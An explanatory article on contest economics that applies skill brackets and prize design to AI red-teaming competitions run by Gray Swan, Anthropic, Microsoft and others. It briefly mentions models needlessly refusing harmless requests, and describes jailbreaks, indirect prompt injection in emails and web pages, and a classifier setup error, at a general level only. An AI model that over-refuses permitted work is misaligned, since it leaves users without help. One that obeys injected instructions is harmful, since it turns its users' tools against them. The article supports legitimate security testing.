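Skill brackets bring everyone into the competition, and a third of the effort comes from people who would otherwise have done nothing. But total effort falls by a quarter and the highest effort by almost half. Each 10% of the fund that the organiser moves from the strong bracket to the weak one lowers effort in the strong bracket by 10 units and raises it in the weak one by only 5. With equal prizes, the fund would have to grow by a third to bring total effort back to 100. Mixed pairs do worst because each strong entrant has only a weak rival to beat.

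In a lottery contest, the three totals are 50, 37.5 and 33.3. The order is the same, but luck makes the mixed pairs less lopsided. *Splitting tournaments* (Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw, 2010) also considers an organiser who wants to maximise the lowest effort made by any entrant. For these four people, that organiser should give the weak bracket the larger prize. If the weak pair compete for two thirds of the fund and the strong pair for one third, all four make an effort of 8.3. With equal prizes, each strong entrant would make an effort of 12.5 and each weak entrant 6.3.

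### When brackets raise total effort

If each unit of effort is as hard to supply as the last, effort is proportional to the prize. When two brackets split a prize fund, their total effort is then a weighted average of what each would produce if its members competed alone for the whole fund. Two brackets can therefore produce more effort than a single contest only if one of them, competing alone for the whole fund, would produce more than the entire field.

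In a lottery contest, splitting competitors into two brackets never raises total effort. Leuven and colleagues point out that the organiser could always do at least as well by giving all the money to the more productive bracket, and at least as well again by letting everyone else join it. In an all-pay auction, the second step can reduce total effort because a much stronger entrant can discourage the others (the exclusion principle). For example, if four people value the fund at 100, 50, 50 and 50, a single contest produces expected total effort of at most 37.5. Pairing the strongest with one of the others, and giving each pair half the fund, produces 43.8. Giving the weaker pair the whole fund would produce 50.

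Brackets can also help if the organiser has to give several prizes anyway. Schools are in this position when they decide whether to teach abler pupils separately, which is called tracking. *Asymmetric All-Pay Contests with Heterogeneous Prizes* (Xiao, 2012) applies a model with several prizes and unequal competitors to tracking, and *Ability grouping in contests* (2023) also discusses tracking.

Suppose a school can offer two places on a course, each worth 50 to two strong pupils and 25 to two weak ones. In a mixed class, a strong pupil who does slightly more than 25 units of work is sure of a place, because only the other strong pupil would do that much. Each strong pupil therefore has a net gain of at least 25. The places are worth at most 100 in total, and the strong pupils keep at least 50 of that, so total effort is at most 50. If the school teaches the two pairs separately and gives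 each class one place, total effort is 75. The drawback is that one place always goes to a weak pupil.

There is more reason to use brackets when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If an effort of e costs e², halving the prize lowers effort by only 29%, so dividing the fund does less harm. For the original four entrants, skill brackets then raise total effort from 13.3 to 16.1, although the highest effort still falls, from 8.0 to 5.8. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) gives a similar example with six people who know only their own ability. Splitting them into two groups of three, with half the prize for each group, raises total effort from 2.10 to 2.43. The paper also proves that if a split raises total effort under one cost curve, it does so under any curve that rises more steeply.

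### Larger groups

Moldovanu and Sela divide entrants into groups at random rather than by skill. They find that when each added unit of effort is as hard for an entrant as the last, one large contest always produces more total effort, and a higher best effort, than several smaller contests that share the same prize fund and have no final.

Many organisers cannot hold one large contest, however, because judges can handle only so many entries or a game allows only so many players. They have to use several rooms, and the question is whether to fill them at random or by skill. Suppose entrants value a room's prize at anywhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and each knows only their own value. In an all-pay auction of this kind, average total effort equals the average value of the second-strongest person in the room. The table compares random rooms with rooms drawn separately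 from the upper and lower halves of the range, all with the same prize:

| People per room | Random room | Upper room | Lower room | Average of upper and lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| 20 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 70.2 |

Sorting by skill raises total effort when people compete in pairs, because a random pair often contains one strong and one weak person. But a random group of 20 nearly always contains at least two strong people who push each other. Sorting people into groups of that size concentrates the strong in half of the groups and leaves the other half with nobody who values the prize highly. An organiser who wants to raise total effort therefore has a better case for brackets in two-person games than in large open competitions.

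*Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size*, by Andreoni and Brownback, reports a laboratory experiment comparing two-person contests for one prize with 20-person contests for ten, so that half the participants won in each. In the larger contests, less skilled participants made less effort and more skilled ones made more. The larger contests also ranked people more accurately, since a good performer in a small group can lose by being matched with an even better one.

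### Finals between group winners

An organiser who wants the best single result can divide the field and then let the group winners meet in a final. Moldovanu and Sela find that, with constant unit costs and enough entrants, this produces a higher best effort than a single contest, and that two groups are better than any larger number. If the prize is worth 100 to the most able person possible, the average highest effort in a very large field approaches these values:

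| Format | Highest effort |
|---|---|
| Single contest | 50.0 |
| Final between two group winners | 66.7 |
| Final between three | 60.0 |
| Final between four | 57.1 |

Two finalists who have each beaten hundreds of rivals are almost certainly both close to the top of the range, and each knows this about the other. The final is therefore nearly an all-pay auction between equals, who compete as hard as the strong pair in the first example. With more finalists, each is less likely to win and the efforts are more spread out.

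Total effort is the same in all four formats if only the overall winner gets a prize. In a very large field, the finalists' effort comes close to that total, so contestants put very little into the first round. The format suits an organiser who will use only the best final entry, but not one who wants useful work from everyone. If extra effort becomes steeply harder to supply, a prize for the losing finalist as well can raise total effort, as Moldovanu and Sela show for a four-person knockout.

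*Incentive Effects of a Cut-Off Score* (2026), which models shortlists, finds that admitting only two finalists raises the highest performance by the same third, compared with having no shortlist. The size of the shortlist does not affect total performance. These benefits are much smaller than those Liu and colleagues reported for shortlists.

### When entrants choose their own contest

Some organisers let people choose their own bracket. At a city marathon with a half marathon and a 10-kilometre race on the same day, runners choose which race to enter, and a larger prize for the longer race does not guarantee that the best runners will enter it. *Economic Contests* (O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 1984) calls it "slumming" when strong people enter the contest meant for the weak, and "climbing" when weak people enter the contest meant for the strong. The paper concludes that an organiser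 can manage both problems.

Leuven and colleagues work out when entrants sort themselves correctly by skill. In their model, entrants choose between two lottery contests with different prizes, see who has joined each one, and then decide how hard to work. In an example with two strong entrants, two weak ones and a skill gap of 2 to 1, each contest first gets half the prize fund. A strong entrant then expects a net gain of 12.5% of the fund from competing against the other strong one, but 18% from moving to the contest with the two weak ones. To keep the strong entrants in the same contest, the organiser has to put at least 59% of the fund there.

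When skills are closer, both strong entrants may choose the poorer contest. If their costs are only 10% lower than the weak entrants', this can happen even when the richer contest offers up to 63% of the money. Neither gains by switching, because they would then face two opponents instead of one. For other divisions of the fund, some people choose between the contests at random in every equilibrium of the model. In all these cases, total effort is no higher than in a single contest for the whole fund.

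The problem is worse in an all-pay auction. The two strong entrants compete away their entire net gain, so either of them would do better against the weak pair, however small the prize there. Voluntary brackets cannot work in this example, so the organiser would need ratings to keep strong entrants out of the weak bracket.

*The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) studies the same choice between contests in a large population, at first treating each person's effort as fixed. Higher prizes attract more good competitors, which raises the standard needed to win. The most able people expect to win anyway, so they mostly choose the contest with higher prizes. The least able expect to lose in both contests and split almost evenly between them. People in the middle are unsure of winning and care most about the standard, so they favour the contest with lower prizes. An organiser who raises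 the prize can therefore end up with entrants of lower average ability.

Leuven and colleagues also describe a field experiment with first-year economics students at the University of Amsterdam. Each student chose one of three tournaments, which offered a single prize of €5,000, €3,000 or €1,000 for the best microeconomics exam result. Students with better school mathematics grades were more likely to choose the higher prizes, but some strong students entered the low-prize tournament and some weak ones entered the high-prize tournament.

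### Promotion and demotion

In permanent brackets, weak entrants compete only for the small prize. Sports leagues often promote the best in the lower bracket and demote the worst in the upper one. *Promotion and demotion contests* (Levy and Zhang, 2022) compares this system with a pooled contest, using lottery contests in which two strong and two weak entrants compete twice. In the pooled version, all four compete for a prize of 100 in each round. With promotion and demotion, the strong pair start in the upper bracket, where the winner of each round gets 100, and the weak pair start in the lower bracket, where the only prize is promotion.

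The second round of the upper bracket matches one strong entrant with one weak one. If the strong entrant is twice as able, each puts in 22.2 units of effort, and the expected net gain is 44.4 for the strong entrant and 11.1 for the weak one. In the first round, the two strong entrants therefore compete for the prize of 100 plus the 44.4 expected from staying in the upper bracket, and each puts in 36.1. The two weak entrants compete only for promotion, which is worth 11.1, and each puts in 2.8. Total effort over both rounds is 122, compared with 100 in the pooled contests, where the weak entrants give up.

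Promotion and demotion can increase effort by making people compete for the right to compete. When everyone is equally able, however, pooling produces total effort of 150 and promotion and demotion only 125, because pooling keeps all four people in contention for the money in both rounds. By the model's formulas, promotion and demotion produce more total effort than pooling once the strong are about 1.64 times as able as the weak. Levy and Zhang also show that brackets without promotion never produce more total effort than pooling in this model.

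They then ran the contests with 304 students in Sydney and found nearly the opposite:

| Ability | Format | Predicted total effort | Observed total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Pooled | 150 | 261 |
| Equal | Promotion and demotion | 125 | 378 |
| 2 to 1 | Pooled | 100 | 310 |
| 2 to 1 | Promotion and demotion | 122 | 339 |

Promotion and demotion raised effort by 45% when competitors had equal ability. When their abilities were unequal, the difference in effort was small enough to be due to chance, but the experiment had only five sessions of each kind and could easily have missed a modest effect.

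In every version, the students spent more than the 200 points on offer. Levy and Zhang attribute this to a desire to win for its own sake. Participants in the lower bracket in the second round had nothing to gain, yet they spent 26 points on average. With a suitable value for winning added, the model predicts that promotion and demotion work better among equals and no better among unequals, as observed. But with that value it predicts a difference of only 6% among equals, far below the actual 45%, so the explanation is incomplete.

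Demotion did not discourage people, since those who had been demoted spent about as much as those who had been in the lower bracket from the start. Newly promoted participants spent less than those who had stayed in the upper bracket, perhaps because they were satisfied with having been promoted.

The evidence on how large the gap should be is also mixed. Levy and Zhang cite an experiment by Büyükboyacı (2016) in which participants chose between two parallel contests, without promotion. Parallel contests did better than a pooled one in both the model and the experiment when ability differences were large.

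### Programmers in rooms of different sizes

The most detailed field evidence on competition at different skill levels comes from the programming platform Topcoder. Boudreau and colleagues studied 2,775 programmers in 755 contests between 2005 and 2007 that awarded cash prizes for first and second place. In each contest, a single room of 15 to 20 people had 75 minutes for the usual three problems. Like the rivalry study, this one covers only the upper of the platform's two divisions.

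Topcoder opened as few rooms as possible without putting more than 20 programmers in any of them. With 400 programmers it needed 20 rooms, but with 401 it needed 21 rooms of about 19. Room size therefore depended on the remainder after dividing the number of programmers by 20, which had nothing to do with how hard or attractive the event was. Topcoder also assigned programmers to rooms at random, so differences in scores between larger and smaller rooms are good evidence of how programmers responded to extra rivals.

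When a room had 19 people instead of 17, the least skilled programmers scored about the same, those in the middle of the skill range scored lower, and only roughly the top 5% scored higher. The theory of added rivals predicts this pattern. The researchers compared all 15 pairs of room sizes and found this pattern in 12. The other three pairs, all among the largest rooms, showed effects close to zero.

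The study varied the number of rivals, not the skill gap between them. It shows that people at different skill levels respond differently to a more crowded contest, but it does not test separate brackets. Nobody in the data moved to a narrower division, so the researchers could not see how such a move would affect scores.

### Simulated divisions

Boudreau and colleagues fitted Moldovanu and Sela's model to the scores, then ran simulations to predict the effects of narrower divisions. The model described the real scores as well as a flexible curve with no theory behind it did, although both left about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

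The simulations split the existing upper division into two, three or four equal parts. Scores rose near the top of each new division, where programmers had a better chance of a prize, and fell near the bottom, where they no longer had weaker competitors to stay ahead of. With four divisions, the most skilled programmers in the top quarter gained about 1,500 points. The largest change in the lower divisions was a gain of 268 points, for the most skilled programmers in the bottom quarter.

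Another simulation used two divisions of equal size and changed how they shared the prize money. These are the effects of giving the upper division seven times as much as the lower, instead of the same amount:

| Simulated change in points | Upper division | Lower division |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +121 | −73 |
| Highest expected score | +1,226 | −330 |

Scores rise by an average of 24 points across both divisions. Raising the highest score by as much without tilting the prizes would have required over 66% more prize money. As in the four-entrant example, a dollar of prize money produces more when strong people compete for it.

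The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The model puts no upper limit on scores, but the three problems were usually worth 1,750 points in total, and the highest score in the data was 1,722. Programmers at the top of the range already scored several times the average of 271, so most of them could not gain another 1,500 points. The simulations also assume that the same people would keep entering, although some in the lower division might leave if most of their prize money went elsewhere.

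Boudreau and colleagues conclude that two divisions may be close to the best arrangement for Topcoder if the platform wants to attract top programmers and also keep those of moderate ability engaged. They also see little harm in letting anyone join. A minimum rating for the upper division keeps large numbers of weak entrants from competing in it.

### Where to draw the boundary

The simulated rise below each cutoff and fall above it follow from the model. Return to the five-person rooms in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and suppose the organiser divides people at 50, with the same prize in every room:

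| Entrant's value | Effort in a random room | Effort in a skill bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 49 | 2.3 | 36.2 |
| 51 | 2.8 | under 0.1 |
| 75 | 19.0 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 90.0 |

An entrant at 49 goes from having little chance of winning to being the favourite, while one at 51 becomes the weakest in the room. Most of the upper bracket also works less than before, because strong entrants in a random room can pull ahead of weaker ones with little effort, while in the upper bracket entrants of middling strength face four good rivals. Only those above about 97 work harder.

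The boundary should therefore fall where few people are just above it. If skill has a natural gap, as between the entrants worth 100 and 50, the organiser should divide the field there. With half the fund in each bracket, the correct boundary produces a total of 75, but misplacing one entrant can reduce this sharply. If one weak entrant joins the strong pair, the total falls to 50, because the other weak entrant wins the lower bracket's prize unopposed. If one strong entrant is alone in the upper bracket, the other three produce at most 18.8.

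Where skill varies smoothly, every boundary leaves some people just above it, so adding brackets puts more people in that position. They have the most to gain from sandbagging into an easier bracket. In the five-person rooms, an entrant with a value of 50 expects a net gain of 10 as the best in the lower bracket and nothing as the worst in the upper one. A larger upper prize would not change this, since the entrant has practically no chance of winning it. Boudreau and colleagues saw no reason for programmers to lose on purpose at Topcoder, where low ratings brought no rewards, but a cash prize reserved for a lower bracket would give them one.

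An organiser who wants more work from weaker entrants can keep everyone in one contest and change the prizes instead of dividing entrants by skill. *Contests to Incentivize a Target Group* (2022) finds that, if every prize is open to everyone, giving equal prizes to a certain number of top finishers gets the most output from a particular group. The best number depends on the group's share of the field and on how ability is distributed inside and outside the group, so the organiser needs to know these facts about the population but does not have to classify each entrant.

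## How AI red-teaming competitions reward unequal participants

In AI red teaming, people test an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would. AI companies and governments hold competitions that offer members of the public money to do this, so that developers can fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. In some competitions, participants look for a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In others, they try to make an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as answering email or buying goods, break its rules. As in the contests described so far, participants may spend many hours and earn nothing. Their skill also varies widely, and organisers often know little about it in advance.

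### Who takes part

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, has run 19 public red-teaming challenges since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its general rules admit adults from most countries, allow one account per person and set no minimum skill level. Entrants license every submission to the company, so it can use the work of people who win nothing.

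Those rules also ban automated tools, so someone who could write software to make thousands of attempts must type each attempt by hand. Like the technical limits in car racing, the ban applies equally to everyone but probably disadvantages the best-equipped entrants most. Huntr's *Inside Job*, a $15,000 contest, has the same ban and erases the standings of anyone who breaks it.

Formal qualifications are a poor guide to skill in AI red-teaming. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The work has since become more technical because participants now have to set up attacks on agents instead of just talking to a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it, although the platform's online community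 still has about 15,000 members.

The relevant skills also differ between competitions. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held in late 2025 with $100,000 in cash and prizes, depended as much on conventional hacking skills as on skill with AI. CrowdStrike advertises *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which has a $100,000 prize pool, as a game that anyone who can type can play. An organiser who sorted people by their record in one of these contests could easily misjudge how they would perform in the other.

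### The 2025 Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan's Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors were the UK government's AI Security Institute and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The attacks took place in 44 simulated scenarios, including one in which an AI medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private.

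The organisers hid the models' names from participants. AI judges ruled on each submission immediately, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* explains how the organisers divided the $171,800 in prizes:

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the fund | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | 50% | Top 40 in each of the first two weeks, top 60 in the third, top 100 overall |
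| Quantity | $45,000 | 26% | Everyone with a success, in proportion to their number of successes |
| First complete break | $25,800 | 15% | $300 to the first person to break all of a week's targets on a given model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | 6% | $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most |
| First-time participants | $5,000 | 3% | $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed |

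Half the prize money went to rank prizes for the most successes. A participant could score only once for each combination of model and target, so a second way of breaking the same target on the same model earned no points. Breaking a robust model earned no more than breaking a weak one, and speed decided ties. The top 100 overall shared $45,000, an average of $450 each, but were only about 5% of participants.

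New targets appeared each week, and the first three weeks had their own leaderboards. Someone who joined late or fell behind could therefore still compete for money, which would have been much harder with a single final prize.

The quantity prizes reached further down the field. The organisers divided them into three pools of $15,000, one for the first two weeks and one for each of the later periods. If participants achieved 3,000 successes in one of these periods, each was worth $5. This resembles a fixed payment per finding, but the rate depended on what everyone else did. With 6,000 successes, each would have been worth only $2.50. For someone with n of the N successes in a pool, one more success added about

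(15,000/N) × (1 − n/N)

An expert with a tenth of 3,000 successes would therefore have gained about $4.50 from one more, because it slightly reduced the value of the expert's earlier successes. The incentives are the same as in a lottery contest, so a strong rival still reduces what everyone else earns, which wouldn't happen with a fixed fee.

Participants also had to earn at least $100 in total before they received any money, and smaller amounts carried over to later competitions. At $5 per success, someone who won nothing else needed 20 successes. If the organisers had divided the entire fund equally among 2,000 people, each would have earned about $86, still below the minimum. The rule saved the organisers from making many small payments, but people who competed only occasionally might never be paid.

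The prizes for a complete break favoured experts most. Suppose a week has nine targets, and an expert has a 90% chance of breaking each one while a less skilled participant has a 60% chance. If successes are independent, the expert breaks all nine 39% of the time and the other participant 1% of the time. The expert is 1.5 times as likely to break a single target but 38 times as likely to break the whole set. The real difference is probably smaller, because an approach that works on one target may work on others too. But experts also benefited from the rules that the winner had to finish first and that one person could win the prize for several models.

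The organisers paid participants for finding needless refusals because a model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. The top 20 participants each received the same amount. A participant's examples counted only if they differed meaningfully from one another, even when they involved different models or targets. Successful attacks did not have to vary in this way.

The prizes for first-time participants were the closest the challenge came to a separate bracket. Anyone who had succeeded in an earlier Gray Swan competition was ineligible, so newcomers didn't have to race against them. Each prize was $100, exactly enough to reach the payment minimum. But an experienced hacker who was new to the platform could still qualify, and awarding the prizes to the first 50 to succeed favoured the most able newcomers and those who started early.

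The ten people with the most successes were also offered fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. For someone who wanted to work in the field, an interview could be worth more than the cash. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors directly from its participants (Gray Swan, 2025). Entrants therefore differed in how much they valued winning, as well as in skill.

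### Contests in indirect prompt injection

In late 2025, Gray Swan began a recurring series of contests on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on the first, which lasted three weeks and tested 13 models in 41 scenarios. This is how it compares with two earlier competitions, the first of which Gray Swan held in September and October 2024:

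| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prize fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Gray Swan contest, 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | – | $40,000 |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| First injection contest, 2025 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

The prize fund per participant was about $63 in the first contest and $86 in each of the other two. In the injection contest, participants could try an attack and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and 13% of those submissions succeeded. A failed attempt took time but lost them no points, so persistent participants could make up for a low success rate.

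Each participant saw the models under different random names, and the default model also varied at random. This kept people from all starting with the same model. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants, which suggests that the average person tried about four of the 13 models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan launched a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Kahn, new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. The rules require a human to direct each agent under test, and anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour is barred from that competition and future ones.

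The relaunched platform also has beginner challenges, which stay open between the major competitions, and certificates that participants can use to show their skills. Gray Swan had already introduced weekly practice challenges in June 2025. Its *Proving Ground* presents them as training for the company's prize competitions. These measures help weaker participants improve, but don't change how a competition scores them.

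The best performers can receive invitations to paid testing work. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI developers, sometimes using models without safeguards, and admits only vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. This somewhat resembles promotion to a higher bracket, but the vetting may assess trustworthiness as much as skill, and nobody who stays in the public competitions is protected from stronger rivals.

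### How unevenly people succeed

The clearest figures on inequality come from the first injection contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, of submissions and of successes. That works out as follows:

| Average per person | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,780 | 79 |
| Successes | 152 | 2.5 |

If the same 50 people led all three counts, they succeeded on about 3% of their attempts, as did everyone else. The large difference in results would then come almost entirely from how often people tried. The most active participants may still have been more skilled, since they may have chosen harder targets. Strong rivals may have discouraged the others from trying more, but many of them may only have wanted to look around.

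A few people also found the attacks that worked most widely. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. In four of the five groups they describe, one participant wrote every attack. The largest group contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting successes would treat these as 63 separate findings, although they all used the same template.

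The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives another set of figures but does not specify which competitions they cover. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once, with an average of 133 successes each. About three quarters never succeeded. Gray Swan's published total of more than $1 million does not show how earnings were distributed, but rank prizes and a payment minimum would tend to make earnings even more concentrated than successes.

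### Points for difficulty and quality

Targets differ in difficulty, just as participants differ in skill. Gray Swan reports that in a contest it held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest of 24 models and 11.4% against the easiest. One success therefore took an average of about 330 attempts on the hardest model and nine on the easiest. If every success counts equally, participants have a strong incentive to spend their time on easy targets until none are left.

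Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition, in which teams attacked an email assistant, gave more points for harder levels. Microsoft ranked teams by total points and broke ties among the top four in favour of the team that had solved its levels earlier on average. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (Microsoft, 2024) lists prizes of $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four teams, who could also present their work at an academic conference. The organisers reserved the right to extend the competition if at least a tenth of the levels had each been solved by three teams or fewer.

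Extra points for difficulty depend on the task, not on who completes it, so they are not a handicap. They usually help stronger competitors. Suppose one team solves ten easy levels and five hard ones, while another solves twelve easy levels. With one point per level, the first team wins 15 to 12. If hard levels are worth three points each, it wins 25 to 12.

The human competition in Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) awarded prizes for overall rank and for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The top seven participants won between $250 and $8,000, and first place received 55% of the $14,600 in rank prizes. The organisers paid $200 for each shortest attack, and a participant could take this prize from the current holder by finding a shorter attack. The $200 prizes gave people a reason to keep working on challenges that others had already solved, and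 let specialists win money without doing well overall.

The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, does not penalise failed attempts, but a higher success rate can decide a tie. This tiebreak favours careful participants over those who try more often.

### Anthropic's invited programme

Anthropic used a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and their pay depended on their success rate.

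Each participant's pay depended on their own results, so the arrangement was closer to payment per finding than to a contest. A strong participant did not directly reduce what others could earn, so weaker participants lacked the usual reason to be discouraged. The invitations worked like a shortlist, although a much larger one than is optimal in contest models.

Paying for partial success also matters a lot to less skilled people. Someone with an independent 60% chance of answering each of ten questions would answer all ten only 0.6% of the time, but would answer six on average. A bounty that paid only for the complete set would therefore give this person almost no reason to take part. But an organiser that only cares about methods that work on every question may not need the partial results it pays for.

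Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no one got more than six. One report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but it had benefited from an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers should test the surrounding infrastructure too.

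### Classifying the rules

These competitions mostly use rank prizes and payments per finding, with a few rules that resemble brackets:

| Rule | Competition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for the most successes or points | 2025 challenge, LLMail-Inject, *The Attacker Moves Second* | Rank prize |
| $500 for each of the top 20 finders of needless refusals | 2025 challenge | Rank prize, equal amounts |
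| $300 for the first complete break of a model | 2025 challenge | Rank prize for speed |
| $200 for the shortest successful attack | *The Attacker Moves Second* | Rank prize for quality |
| Pool divided in proportion to successes | 2025 challenge | Payment per finding, at a rate that depends on rivals |
| Up to $15,000, depending on success rate | Anthropic's programme | Payment per finding |
| $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed | 2025 challenge | Partial bracket |
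| Private competitions for vetted people | Gray Swan | Bracket by invitation |

None of these organisers appears to have used either kind of handicap, barred the strongest participants or divided the whole field into skill brackets with separate cash prizes. In the 2025 challenge, past results affected only who could win the newcomers' prize. Gray Swan rates participants on their performance, so it already has some of the information that handicaps or brackets would require.

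## Choosing a reward rule for a red-teaming competition

AI red-teaming competitions mostly pay for many successful attacks, which rewards total effort. But an organiser gains little from another version of an attack it already has. It is more likely to want the hardest failure anyone can produce, as many distinct failures as possible, or an estimate of how robust the system is.

### The hardest failure

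An organiser looking for one very serious failure, such as a universal jailbreak, cares about the best single result. In contest models, one large prize and competition between strong entrants generally work best for this aim. But in these models more effort reliably produces better work, which is often false in red teaming. One person can search for a week and find nothing, while another succeeds in an hour.

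*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models this kind of search. Each person knows their own cost of searching and takes part only if their chance of winning justifies it. If several people succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize. A single prize again works best, giving the highest chance that somebody succeeds.

Inviting more people can lower the chance that someone succeeds, because each expects more competition. In one example, everyone who searches succeeds, but most people's search costs are close to the value of the prize. The chance of success falls from 31% with two people invited to 29% with four, then starts to rise. This matters less when the target is hard to find, since rivals will probably fail too. An organiser looking for a rare failure therefore has little reason to limit entry.

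Even inviting a huge crowd may not ensure that anyone succeeds. Suppose the prize is $1,000, each searcher has an even chance of success, and costs are spread evenly between $250 and $1,250. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 48% with ten people invited and 79% with 1,000, and it never exceeds about 80%. If costs instead run from zero to $1,000, inviting 100 people raises the chance to 99%. It therefore helps to attract people who would search for little or no money. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, surveyed people who look for software flaws and found that they valued money and learning most and reputation among the least. A leaderboard may therefore attract fewer people than a chance to learn.

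The organiser can also pay more for serious failures. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) that reports of exceptional quality then rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Google programmes that had not changed their rewards showed no significant increase in such reports. The number of new researchers stayed about the same, but a few of them were very productive, and existing researchers also found more high-value bugs. Google did not assign the increase at random, so something else could have contributed. The results still suggest that higher top rewards attract and redirect experts without bringing in many more people.

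### The number of distinct failures

An organiser who wants many different failures has to consider how much entrants' findings overlap, which contest models don't account for when they add up everyone's effort. In an example with invented numbers, a system has ten flaws. An expert has a 50% chance of finding each of flaws 1 to 8 but cannot find flaws 9 and 10. A novice has a 10% chance of finding each of flaws 7 to 10 but cannot find the others. Everyone searches independently.

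One expert finds four flaws on average. A second also finds four on average, but the first has already found two of them, so the second adds two. Ten novices together have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding any given flaw from 7 to 10. On average, they add 1.3 flaws to the first expert's total from the two that experts cannot find, and 0.65 from the two that the first expert may have missed.

| Added to the search | Successes | New flaws, after one expert | New flaws, after two experts |
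|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten novices | 4 | 1.95 | 1.6 |

Adding ten novices always produces as many successes as adding another expert, but after two experts the novices add considerably more new flaws. This depends on the novices finding flaws that experts miss. If they could find only flaws 5 to 8, they would add 1.3 new flaws after one expert and 0.65 after two, fewer than another expert would add in either case.

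Research on bug bounties supports wide participation, though not conclusively. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found (a scaling exponent of 1.10). Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues conclude that people bring different skills, and advise programmes to recruit newcomers rather than focus on keeping their best performers.

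However, a programme with more bugs to find may also attract more researchers. The data are also records of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing. If so, each additional researcher in the data brings at least one bug by definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* describes an MIT study of 61 HackerOne programmes and one at Facebook, in which a small elite produced the most and the best reports. Both findings can be true, since in the ten-flaw example one expert produces as many successes as ten novices. The value of including novices depends on how many flaws they find that the experts would have missed.

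An organiser with this aim might accept less total effort to get work from different people. Paying extra for a new kind of failure rewards variety directly. Prizes reserved for weaker entrants add variety only if those entrants look in different places from the stronger ones.

### An estimate of robustness

An organiser who wants to measure robustness needs comparable effort on every system, rather than the most effort possible. Competition results usually reflect both a model's robustness and the skill and persistence of its attackers. Suppose that, on each of two equally robust models, 10% of experts' attempts and 2% of novices' attempts succeed. If experts make 80% of the attempts on model A and 20% of those on model B, the success rates will be 8.4% and 3.6%, making model B look more than twice as robust.

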